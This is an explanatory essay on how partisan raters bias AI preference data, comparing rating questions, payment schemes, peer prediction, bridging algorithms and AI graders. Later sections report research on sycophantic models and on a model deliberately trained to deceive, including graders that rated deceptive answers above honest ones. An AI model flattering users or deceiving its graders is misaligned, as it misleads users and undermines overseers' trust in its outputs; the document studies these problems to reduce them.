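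The accuracy and panel questions each produce one hard label per rater. If several raters judge the same pair, the company can keep every label or replace them with one soft label, the share who chose A. Both lead to the same score gap. Taking a majority vote first changes the gap, because it turns both a 52–48 split and a 95–5 split into a 1. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) describes research in which this kind of aggregation rewarded models equally for decisive choices, whether or not most raters had agreed. It recommends keeping the disagreement in preference datasets.

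Replies to the share question need one more step. If a rater predicts that a share s_D of Democrats and a share s_R of Republicans would choose A, the *weighted share* is

μ = w · s_D + (1 − w) · s_R

and the company averages it over raters. The weight w is the company's decision about whom the model should answer to. With w at 0.5, predictions of 65% and 35% give a label of 0.5 and no score gap. The label no longer depends directly on how many raters are Democrats, although it still depends on how well they predict.

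A less obvious problem is that hard labels from the panel question can exaggerate how strongly people prefer an answer. Standard reward modelling treats each label as a random draw from the population's preferences, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains. If 55% of people prefer A, about 55% of labels should favour A. But a rater who answers the panel question is guessing which answer the majority prefers, not reporting his own preference. Suppose the panel would prefer A by 55 to 45, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, and 90% of raters guess this correctly. Then 90% of labels favour A, and the reward model learns a gap of 2.20, because training treats raters' agreement about which answer is ahead as a strong preference for it. Survey answers about who would win in 1984 exaggerated Reagan's support in the same way.

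### The 70/30 pool with the panel question

In the pool of 70% Democrats, raters chose their own side's forecast 65% of the time when asked which was better. Assume that they would expect a mixed panel to favour their own side only 55% of the time. Nobody has measured this figure for ratings of AI answers. The Democratic forecast would then win

0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.52

of the choices, and the score gap would fall from 0.24 to 0.08. Most of the benefit depends on the assumed 55%, as other values show:

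| How often raters pick their own side | Democratic forecast's share of choices | Score gap | Share after training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 52% | 0.08 | 60% |
| 65% (same as own-choice) | 56% | 0.24 | 77% |
| 75% | 60% | 0.41 | 88% |

The panel question reduces the bias only if raters predict their own side's success less often than they now choose their own side. If they predicted it 75% of the time, the question would make the bias worse.

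They may not, because people who have to guess tend to guess the outcome they want, according to Krizan and Windschitl. The two forecasts in this example are equally good, so a balanced panel would split evenly, and a rater asked which one it would rate higher has no right answer to give and must guess. The share question doesn't force a guess because it lets a rater predict an even split. Adding a third button, "about equal", would therefore be an easy way to improve the panel question, and the company would record that answer as a soft label of 0.5.

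### When most people dislike the accurate answer

A panel can also be wrong. Suppose a user asks, "Will our city's new rail line open on schedule?" One answer says no, because the tunnelling contract is a year behind. The other says yes and gives a weaker argument. The first answer is accurate, but 60% of people in both parties prefer the second, since everyone wants the railway. With invented figures, the four questions would treat the accurate answer as follows:

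| Question | Accurate answer's share | Score gap | Share after training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-choice: which is better? | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |
| Panel: which would more people rate higher? | 20% | −1.39 | 0.1% |
| Share: how many would choose it? | 40% | −0.41 | 12% |
| Accuracy: which will prove right? | 55% | 0.20 | 73% |

The second row assumes that 80% of raters correctly predict the panel's choice. Under the own-choice question, the 40% of raters who prefer the accurate answer pick it, so it still gets 40% of the choices. Under the panel question, half of those raters pick the other answer because they know the panel will prefer it. The accurate answer loses more often as raters get better at predicting the panel, and it would never win if they all predicted correctly.

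The share question makes the result no better or worse here, provided that raters predict the 40% correctly. Only the accuracy question can correct the result, and only because some raters who want the railway on time doubt that it will be. If wanting it on time had led all of them to believe the schedule, the accuracy question would fail as well.

This makes the panel question a poor choice for questions that events or records will settle. It would train the model to tell people what most of them want to hear, and a politically balanced panel doesn't prevent this when both parties want to hear the same thing.

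### Can the wording change what raters record?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether wording alone can change preference data. Their participants compared two paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules first, so they all had the same goal and could differ only in how they judged the paths.

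The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three questions, nine people to each:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The second question was meant to make people add up the points earned on the path shown, and the third to make them judge how close each move was to the best one available. The two judgments can conflict, because a path can collect several coins while heading away from the destination.

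Asking about immediate outcomes shifted people's choices toward the intended standard. The effect was small but statistically significant (p < 0.05), though this evidence is weaker than it looks because the test treated dozens of choices from nine people as independent. Asking about decision-making also moved choices in that direction, but the difference could easily be chance. When the researchers trained reward functions on the choices, both altered questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the plain question did.

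In a follow-up experiment, however, one question did not work as intended. The researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place and put each of three questions to ten people. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was supposed to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. It did not significantly move their choices toward that standard, but it did move them significantly toward judging the quality of the decisions, which was the aim of a different question. A company's rewritten rating question could also have an unintended effect, so the company should check what the new wording measures before collecting 100,000 labels.

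Training participants worked better than changing the wording. In another of the experiments, participants learned to calculate one of the two standards and practised with feedback. With ten people per group, both standards clearly affected their choices (p < 0.01). When other participants learned a standard in one game and then judged paths in a different one, only the simpler standard carried over. This suggests that for AI ratings, a practice round in which raters predict a panel's choices and then see the real ones might do more than a new sentence at the top of the screen.

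None of these participants predicted anyone else's judgment or had a political stake in the answer. The experiments make it plausible that wording matters for preference data, but they can't show that an expectation question would reduce desirability bias.

### Can people predict each other's labels?

Chung, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers*, asked 1,960 crowd workers to label the emotion in photographs of 40 faces, chosen to be hard to read, on a five-step scale from negative to positive. They wanted to know how a larger group's answers would be spread across the scale. Some workers gave their own view. Others imagined 100 crowd workers doing the task and estimated what those workers would choose. In each version, workers either picked one label, ticked several, ranked them or divided 100 tokens among them.

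Predicting other people helped in only one of the four formats. Workers who ticked every label they thought others would choose matched the accuracy of the ordinary method with 40% fewer people and 21.4% less working time. Most of that gain seems to have come from ticking several labels rather than from predicting others. At equal working time, Chung and colleagues found that workers who ticked the labels they expected others to choose did not do significantly better than workers who ticked their own choices.

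The questions proposed here most resemble the formats that did not benefit. Picking the label that most others would choose, as in the panel question, was no more accurate than picking one's own. Dividing tokens to match the crowd, as in the share question, was no more accurate than dividing them by one's own view, and workers put too many tokens on too few labels. The successful format would be hard to use here, because a rater with only two answers to consider would nearly always tick both. Chung and colleagues also limit their findings to tasks where people disagree mainly because the material is ambiguous, and ambiguity is seldom the main reason Democrats and Republicans disagree about guns.

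*Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) reports a closer test of the remedy. In two survey experiments, Democrats and Republicans used a simple definition to judge whether statements were arguments, then said what they believed other people would judge. The parties differed less in these beliefs than in their own judgments. This is encouraging, but we would expect some narrowing when both parties predict the same group's judgments, even if they predict them badly, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the labels are more accurate. People also have less reason to hope for a particular answer when judging whether a statement is an argument than when forecasting an election, and the experiments did not involve pairs of AI answers or a reward model.

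### Predicting the other party

The share question requires raters to know how the other party thinks. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) tested this knowledge in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, using 2,310 YouTube comments on news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Each comment went to about 20 Americans, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six independents. These raters said how offensive they found it and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find it.

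Their recruitment also suggests that a lopsided pool is realistic. Of the 117 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in a pilot, 66% were Democrats and 23% were Republicans, a split of about 74 to 26 among supporters of the two parties.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels match perfectly and 0 when they match no more often than chance would produce:

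| Labels compared | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' own and Republicans' own | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats' predictions for Republicans and Republicans' own | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' predictions for Democrats and Democrats' own | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

On general politics, Democrats who predicted Republicans' answers came only slightly closer to the real answers than Democrats who gave their own opinion. Republicans predicting Democrats did about as badly. On abortion and guns, where a company would most want to know what each party thinks, the predictions were no better than chance.

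The results for guns may be weak evidence about partisanship. Independents' labels on those comments didn't match anyone else's either, which suggests that the labels were noisy. As few as six people from a group judged each comment, so one or two careless workers could change the group's verdict. The results for abortion are more informative, because independents and Republicans agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.36.

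On the same abortion comments, Republicans and independents agreed fairly well about what Democrats would find offensive (0.57), yet neither group's predictions matched Democrats' actual labels better than chance. On general politics, Democrats' and independents' predictions about Republicans matched each other (0.49) more closely than either group's matched Republicans' own labels. Companies often treat agreement among raters as a sign of quality. Here they would have accepted a shared misconception as good data, and a reward model would have learned it.

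### Two errors that pull in opposite directions

People tend to overestimate how many others share their views, which psychologists call the *false consensus effect*. In a 1977 experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues, students who agreed to walk around campus wearing an advertising board guessed that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused guessed 33%.

Some of this is sensible, since a rater's own choice, like a voter's own vote, is evidence about other people's. If a rater starts out thinking every possible split of opinion equally likely and then finds that she prefers answer A, by Bayes' rule she should expect two-thirds of other people to prefer it too. Her best reply to the panel question is therefore her own choice. If all raters were in her position, the panel question would produce the same labels as the own-choice question. Rewriting the question can help only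 if raters know something about how their own views differ from other people's.

Raters may also have an exaggerated picture of the other party, which would have the opposite effect. Return to the 70/30 pool and the share question, and suppose that in reality 65% of each party prefers its own side's forecast. Every rater knows this about their own party but believes that 85% of the other party is loyal. Democrats then predict that 65% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans would choose the Democratic forecast, an average of 40%. Republicans predict 85% and 35%, an average of 60%. Across the pool, the label is

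0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.46

The score gap is −0.16, so the reward model favours the Republican forecast even though most raters are Democrats. False consensus reverses this. If each rater instead thinks the other party is 10 points closer to their own view than it is, Democrats predict 55% on average and Republicans 45%. The label is then 0.52, the same result that the assumed 55% gave for the panel question.

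Real raters probably make both errors, and no study of AI ratings shows which is larger, so a company can't predict even the direction of the remaining bias. If it knows each rater's party, it can average the Democrats' and Republicans' predictions separately and weight the two averages equally, which brings the label back to 0.5 in both examples. But it could balance ordinary own-choice ratings the same way, without asking raters to predict anything.

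### Do the conditions for citizen forecasting hold?

Asking voters which candidate will win works best when they have private information about other people, when their errors fall on both sides of the truth, and when forecasters have past results to correct the remaining bias.

The first condition holds best for the accuracy question, at least when the answers are about elections. A rater asked which forecast of her state's senate race will prove right can draw on what her neighbours are saying, as a voter can. The condition is much less likely to hold for the panel and share questions, because people talk to friends about candidates but hardly anyone knows how their friends would choose between two chatbot answers about gun control. Raters usually work alone, and many will guess from a stereotype or their own opinion. The predictions in Weerasooriya and colleagues' study look much like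 the result of such guessing.

Errors are also less likely to cancel in a pool that is 70% Democrats than in a national survey. Even a balanced pool would not cancel errors that everyone shares, such as those that come from hoping the railway will open on time or from a common misconception about one party.

The third condition is the most promising because a company can create the results it needs, whereas an election forecaster waits years for another one. The company can recruit 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, have them compare a sample of its pairs, and check its raters' predictions against the panel's choices. Suppose raters predict that 85% of the other party would pick its own side's answer, but only 65% of that party's panelists do. In log-odds, the prediction is 1.73 and the panel's result is 0.62, so the company could multiply the log-odds of similar predictions by about 0.36 before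 turning them into labels.

The correction would have to be estimated from many pairs, since 100 people measure the split on one pair only to within about 10 percentage points. It would also have to be estimated separately for each topic. Rescaling can't supply information that raters lacked, and in Weerasooriya and colleagues' data, predictions about general politics contained some usable information while those about abortion and guns contained almost none.

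## Rewarding honest ratings when the truth is unknown

Paying raters more when they say what they really think might stop them from reporting hopes as predictions, which rewording the question can't do. Such payments are easiest to arrange for forecasts, because the company will eventually know which ones were right.

### Paying for forecasts

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which people expect to earn most by reporting the probability they actually believe. For an election forecast, one such formula is

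payment = $10 × [1 − (o − q)²]

Here q is the reported probability that the Democrat will win, and o is 1 if the Democrat wins and 0 otherwise. Take a Republican rater who gives the Democrat a 70% chance but would rather not admit it:

| He reports | If the Democrat wins | If the Republican wins | What he expects to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 65% | $8.78 | $5.78 | $7.88 |
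| 40% | $6.40 | $8.40 | $7.00 |

Reporting 40%, which is 30 points from his true belief, costs the rater 90 cents on average, but shifting his answer by 5 points costs him less than 3 cents. The expected loss is $10 times the square of the distortion (with 5 points counted as 0.05), so the formula deters large distortions much better than small ones.

Some payment formulas that look fair encourage exaggeration. If the company paid $10 times the probability he gave to the actual winner, he would expect $5.80 for reporting his true estimate of 70% and $7.00 for reporting 100%. A fixed prize for choosing the forecast that turns out right is safer because it gives him a reason to pick the more likely winner, though it doesn't reveal how sure he is.

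No payment formula removes a sincere mistake. If hope has already lowered a rater's real estimate from 70% to 55%, he expects to earn the most by reporting 55%. Paying for accuracy therefore helps only to the extent that partisan answers are insincere expressions of support for one's side, or careless guesses that people would correct if they had a reason to.

### Cheering or sincere hope?

American unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under Ronald Reagan. In 1988, more than 80% of strong Republicans said it had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether gaps like this reflect what people believe. In national surveys in 2004 and 2008, they asked 2,129 Americans five questions each about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They offered some respondents $1 or $2 for each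 correct answer. In the second survey, instead of offering money to another group, they explained that the questions had right and wrong answers and asked people to be as accurate as they could.

Both the payments and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between the parties. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) also studied payments for correct answers in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, and Prior and colleagues describe those results as broadly consistent with their own.

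A smaller gap doesn't prove that people had been knowingly giving false answers. Prior and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know the unemployment rate may reason that it must be high because the other party is in power, then think harder when a dollar depends on it. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (2019) notes that people construct many survey answers on the spot, which makes belief even harder to distinguish from cheering. A company collecting ratings may not need to know which happened, since its data would be less partisan either way. Adding the appeal to a rating screen costs almost nothing, so it's worth trying first.

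Forecasts are a harder case because nobody can look up the answer. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, asked 770 American football fans to predict the winner of one professional game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted the same set of games as neutrals. They randomly offered each fan either a $5 or a $50 gift certificate for a correct prediction.

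Of the fans predicting their own team's game, 81.0% picked their team when offered $5 and 75.7% did when offered $50, a difference that could easily be chance. Slightly more than half supported the stronger team according to the betting odds, so many of these picks were sensible. But supporters of the stronger team had about 4.5 times neutral fans' odds of picking it, and supporters of the weaker team had about a fifth of neutral fans' odds of picking the stronger team.

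Simmons and Massey then looked only at "true believers", the 313 people who said they genuinely believed their prediction, were extremely motivated to be accurate, and gave two other answers consistent with this. The bias was smaller in this group but still clear. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the optimism was sincere, because people answered these questions after making their pick and may have been justifying it. Simmons and Massey think a small share of fans picked their team without fully believing it would win.

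Experience doesn't seem to correct the bias either. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected fans' predictions in every week of the 2008 season, with rewards for accuracy and plenty of feedback. Fans were as optimistic about their teams after four months as they had been after four weeks.

Rating election forecasts is more like predicting football games than answering questions about unemployment. Raters can't know the result, and many care about it at least as much as fans care about a game. Payment would probably reduce how often raters knowingly favor their own side, but most of their wishful thinking would remain. It is more likely to help with answers about settled facts.

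A company can also pay for accuracy on a disputed question if it asks raters for something it can check. If it already checks raters' predictions against a mixed panel's choices, it could pay them more for a smaller squared error. But this rewards raters for predicting the panel's choices, not for knowing whether the gun law reduced homicides. Without a panel or a known result, the company can only compare ratings with other ratings.

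### Paying raters by comparing them with each other

*Peer prediction* pays people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays a rater for choosing the same answer as a randomly selected peer. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) calls this output agreement.

Output agreement would make matters worse in the pool of 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans, where each group chooses its own side's forecast 65% of the time. The Democratic forecast gets 56% of all choices, so a rater who always picks it will agree with a random peer 56% of the time. An honest Democrat will agree 52% of the time and an honest Republican 48%, so both would earn more by always picking the Democratic forecast.

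The *peer truth serum* corrects for this by dividing the payment for agreement by how common the answer is. Always picking the Democratic forecast then earns 0.56/0.56 on average, and always picking the Republican one earns 0.44/0.44, so both earn 1. A rater earns more by answering honestly if her own preference raises her estimate of how many peers share it. Suppose she prefers the Republican forecast and therefore expects 50% of her peers to choose it, rather than 44%. She can expect to earn 0.50/0.44, or 1.14, by choosing it and 0.50/0.56, or 0.89, by choosing the Democratic one.

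This works only if the company keeps track of which side each answer favours. If it records only "A" and "B" and shows the answers in random order, both labels are equally common and the correction disappears. Raters could again earn more by always choosing the Democratic forecast.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the behavioural economist Dražen Prelec proposed the *Bayesian truth serum*, in which each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The company pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. It doesn't need to know in advance how common each answer is.

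This should encourage honesty, as the example of the rater who started with no idea how opinion was divided shows. She takes her own preference as a sign that two-thirds of people share it. Suppose she prefers answer B. She assumes that others who prefer B will also predict 67% for B, while those who prefer A will predict only 33%, so she expects the average prediction to be 56%. Since she expects the true share to be 67%, she expects B to be surprisingly common, meaning more common than people predict, and she should give it as her answer. By the same reasoning, a rater who prefers A should answer A.

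Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the two parts of the payment as

information score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ)

prediction score = Σ x̄ⱼ · ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

In the first formula, k is the answer the rater gave, x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. In the second, yⱼ is the rater's own predicted share for answer j, and the sum runs over all the answers. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

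Suppose 56% of the pool chooses the Democratic forecast (A) over the Republican one (B). Democrats predict that 68% will choose A, and Republicans predict 45%. The geometric means of the predictions are 60% for A and 38% for B, which gives an information score of −0.07 for choosing A and +0.16 for choosing B. The prediction scores are −0.03 for Democrats and −0.02 for Republicans. Adding the two scores with equal weight gives −0.10 for a Democrat who chose A and +0.13 for a Republican who chose B. A company would add a fixed amount to everyone's score so that raters with negative scores didn't owe it money.

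The method can fail with these scores, because anyone who foresaw the predictions would earn more by choosing B, including the 56% who think A is better. Prelec's argument for honesty assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be divided and differs only in their own opinion. In the example, the rater could work out what people who preferred A would predict because she assumed they had started with the same beliefs as her. Democrats and Republicans who follow different news, or who have mistaken beliefs about each other, probably don't share a prior.

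Even when the method works, it rewards raters for reporting their real opinions, which may be wrong. The guarantee also applies to large groups, and it ensures only that each person earns the highest reward by being honest if everyone else is honest.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same idea to choose between answers. Their *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer that more people give than the crowd predicted.

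Suppose a survey asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. In this invented example, 60% say yes and expect 90% of people to agree. The other 40% know that the capital is Canberra but also that the mistake is common, so they expect 65% to say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 80%, well above the actual 60%, so the rule selects "no", which is correct even though most people said yes. The rule works here because the minority knows the correct answer and also knows that many people get it wrong.

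The rule could correct for a hope that both parties share. In the railway example, 60% of people preferred the unrealistic answer that the line would open on time. If they expected 80% of people to prefer it, and the other 40% expected 70% to, the average prediction would be 76%. Because the actual share was lower, the rule would select the accurate answer, which the panel question had made even less likely to win.

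Partisan hopes are a different matter. In the 70/30 pool, 56% choose A in every row of this table, and only the predictions change:

| Democrats predict for A | Republicans predict for A | Average prediction | Answer selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 45% | 61% | B |
| 60% | 45% | 55.5% | A |
| 68% | 25% | 55.1% | A |
| 60% | 25% | 49.5% | A |

Wishful predictions hurt the answer their makers want. If Republicans cut their prediction for A from 45% to 25%, the average prediction falls just below 56%, and the Republican forecast loses. If Democrats instead raise their prediction from 60% to 68% while Republicans stay at 45%, the Democratic forecast loses. The answers and choices are the same in each case, so the result depends only on which group's predictions about other people are more wishful.

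The two forecasts in this example are equally good, so neither should win. The rule produces a tie only if the average prediction is exactly 56%. If raters made the first row's predictions for every mirrored pair, the Republican forecast would win every time. A reward model trained on those labels would keep widening the score gap, because no finite gap minimises the loss when one side always wins. The company could record a tie whenever the actual share is close to the prediction, but it would have to decide how close without evidence from AI ratings.

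### Recent uses with AI

Three recent papers apply these ideas to AI, but none of them paid human raters under the methods they propose.

Zhang and colleagues study the setting closest to that of a company collecting preference data, and they cite such data collection as one reason for their work. Most peer-prediction methods guarantee that honesty gives the highest *average* score. That is enough if pay rises in proportion to the score, but companies often prefer to pay a bonus to everyone above a cutoff. A rater may then do better with a riskier strategy. Under the peer truth serum, for example, always giving the rarer answer lowers the average score but raises the chance of the highest possible payment on any one question.

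Zhang and colleagues therefore look for methods in which answering honestly gives a rater the best chance of reaching any cutoff. For questions with two answers, they propose *enforced agreement*, which sets in advance how many of a rater's answers should be "A". If a rater says "A" too often, the method switches the surplus, chosen at random, to "B" before counting agreements with a peer, so always giving the popular answer gains the rater nothing.

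They prove that this works if a peer is more likely to say "A" when the rater does. A pool of partisan raters can violate that condition. With mirrored pairs in random order, a Democrat and a Republican who each favour their own side 65% of the time agree on only 45.5% of pairs, so a Republican paired with a Democrat would earn more by reversing every answer. Zhang and colleagues tested their method on simulated raters, and used people's labels of chemical compounds and tweets only to estimate how closely two raters' answers are related.

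Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train SmolLM3, a small model, not to give in to users. For each true-or-false question, the model produced 64 answers while a simulated user pressed a particular view. With each answer, it also predicted how many people would say "true". The researchers scored the answers against one another, as if they came from 64 people, and trained the model to favor answers that scored well. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

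The result only partly extended to other models. On the same test, only one of four other small models improved significantly, and only with one of two prompt formats. All five models held their position longer in conversations with repeated pressure, but only three did so significantly. A simpler method that trained on correct answers did slightly better with about one-eightieth of the computation. Rewarding only the accuracy of predictions also reduced sycophancy nearly as much as the full reward. The researchers can't explain this, since that part of the reward doesn't depend on the answer given.

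The 64 answers also came from a single set of model weights, so Mytsyk and colleagues can argue that the shared prior holds automatically, but that argument doesn't apply to a pool of Democrats and Republicans.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small "expert" model predict one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. An answer scored well if reading it improved the expert's prediction. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which made it less accurate. Further training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even when the expert was about one-sixtieth of the model's size.

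The method worked best in mathematics and science. Across science and technical subjects, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.66. It was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate models tended to score higher. Questions about gun laws and elections are probably closer to the humanities and general knowledge than to physics. In one test with four models, the expert also scored deceptive answers higher than honest ones once at least two of the models were deceptive, although a much smaller expert was less prone to this.

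Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice. They prove that honesty can still be close to the best strategy when people start with different beliefs, if there are enough participants and experts, both groups come independently from the same population, and the differences between their beliefs are bounded. A large, mixed pool of raters might meet those conditions better than a small one recruited through a single vendor. But the theorem is about whether people report their beliefs honestly, so a Democrat who sincerely overestimates her candidate's chances would still count as honest.

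## Testing the expectation question against other remedies

Neither payments nor a new question can correct raters who sincerely believe what they hope is true. A company that wants less partisan ratings could also try remedies such as a balanced pool of raters, a checklist or an AI grader. Nobody appears to have tested these against an expectation question in a single trial. The proposed trial has seven arms, but three can use the same ratings, which lowers the cost. It leaves out the penalty on agreement, which changes training rather than the ratings, and truth-serum payments, which assume a shared prior that Democrats and Republicans probably lack.

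### Three arms from one set of ratings

In the control arm, the company's usual raters answer the own-choice question, "Which answer is better?" Suppose again that 70% are Democrats, 30% are Republicans, and each group chooses the more congenial of two equally good forecasts 65% of the time.

The second arm reweights these ratings so that each party counts for half. During training, the company multiplies the loss for each Democrat's choice by 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and for each Republican's choice by 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. The Democratic forecast's share falls from 56% to 50%. Giving the smaller group of Republicans more weight reduces precision, so 1,000 reweighted ratings are about as informative as 840 ordinary ones. Recruiting more Republicans would avoid this loss, if the company can find them. Neither remedy changes how raters judge, so the partisan gap stays at 30 points.

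In the third arm, an answer counts as better only when raters from both parties prefer it. In the simplest version, five Democrats and five Republicans judge each pair, and an answer wins if most raters in each group prefer it. With two equally good forecasts, the two majorities would agree on only 36% of pairs, and each side would win half of those.

The agreement rule is sensitive to differences in how strongly each party favors its own side. Suppose Republicans choose their own side's forecast only 60% of the time. The Democratic forecast would then win 52.5% of choices in a reweighted pool, a score gap of 0.10, but 60% of the pairs that count under the agreement rule, a score gap of 0.41. This is because the majorities can agree on a mirrored pair only if one party's majority chooses the other side's forecast, and Republican majorities would do that more often.

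Community Notes, the system in which users of X add notes to misleading posts, has a subtler way of finding agreement, which its designers call bridging. Users rate a note as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). As *Community Notes by X* explains, the algorithm then models each rating as a sum of four terms:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is a constant, i_u is how generously the user tends to rate, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's slant. The algorithm infers both from past ratings. If only one side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support and i_n stays low. X shows a note only when i_n is high enough.

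A company could fit a similar model to choices between answers:

log-odds of choosing the Democratic answer = s + v · t

Here s is the part of the judgment that both parties share, t is the effect of party on that pair, and v is +1 for Democrats, −1 for Republicans and 0 for independents. Taking v from the survey avoids inferring raters' politics from the choices under study. In the example with unequal leans, the log-odds are 0.62 for Democrats and −0.41 for Republicans, so s is 0.11. This is close to the reweighted result and about a quarter of the lean under the majority rule. The trial should therefore use this model for its agreement arm and run the majority rule as a variation, since both need only the control arm's ratings.

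Requiring agreement is hard in practice because partisans often disagree. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* looked at almost two million notes and found that X never displayed the vast majority because raters who disagreed on the issue didn't reach a consensus. A company that strictly required agreement would likewise lose many of its ratings on guns and abortion. It could keep those pairs by recording disagreements as ties, but this would cause problems on settled facts. If most Republicans chose a false answer about who won the 2020 election and most Democrats chose the true one, the reward model would learn that the two answers were equally good.

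### Three arms that change the rater's task

Raters in the expectation arm answer the accuracy question for forecasts and facts, and the share question for values. For forecasts and facts, all the human arms should have an "about equal" button. If only the expectation arm had one, a smaller gap in that arm could come from the button rather than the wording.

Another arm separates the people who write prompts from the people who rate the answers. It needs its own comparison group because the other arms use neutral prompts written by the company, so nobody in them judges an answer to their own question. One group of raters writes questions about assigned races and policies, then judges the answers. A second group judges the same pairs, with each prompt going to someone other than its author. Both groups see the leading questions that people naturally write, and they differ only in whether raters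 wrote the prompts themselves. This would also be the first direct test of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about author-coupled ratings.

In the last human arm, raters get written criteria and the sources they need to apply them. For an election forecast, the checklist might read:

- Do the poll figures match the linked polls?
- Does the answer mention the strongest evidence against its forecast?
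- Does the evidence justify the answer's stated confidence?

Raters score both answers on each criterion, and the higher total wins. This may reduce partisan bias, which shrank in Kuru and colleagues' research when one poll was visibly better than the other. But the first criterion is the only one raters can check by looking up the answer. Their hopes can still affect their scores on the third, since they can always judge the confidence of an unwelcome forecast unjustified. The company should compute the partisan gap for each criterion separately, and may find that most of the improvement comes from the checkable ones.

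### AI graders

In the seventh arm, a language model chooses the better answer. The model doesn't vote in elections, and it can judge 100,000 pairs in a day. The best-documented political uses of AI graders are OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of finished chatbots, which show how consistently a model can apply a written standard.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. On the border, for example, one prompt complains of "racist border militarization" and another begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded the answers for five faults:

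- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Emotionally charged liberal prompts made the models less neutral than charged conservative prompts did. Even OpenAI's reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, didn't score zero, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging whether one is unbiased.

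OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, which makes the figure less impressive. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations found that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's users were similar, OpenAI's estimate would mean that fewer than about one in 575 political responses showed signs of bias.

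Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model helped both sides equally well, whether it acknowledged opposing views, and whether it refused. On the first measure, even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

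The grader was scoring its own answers as well as its competitors', so Anthropic repeated part of the work with other graders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. These percentages make the graders look more reliable than they are, because some agreement happens by chance. Two graders who each randomly called 90% of pairs even-handed would still agree 82% of the time. Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake.

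Where the AI graders disagreed, they seem to have interpreted the standard differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user asked, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive answer. Claude graded those pairs as failing. Choosing a grader therefore partly means choosing a standard, and a company that trains a reward model on one grader's labels will build that grader's standard into the model.

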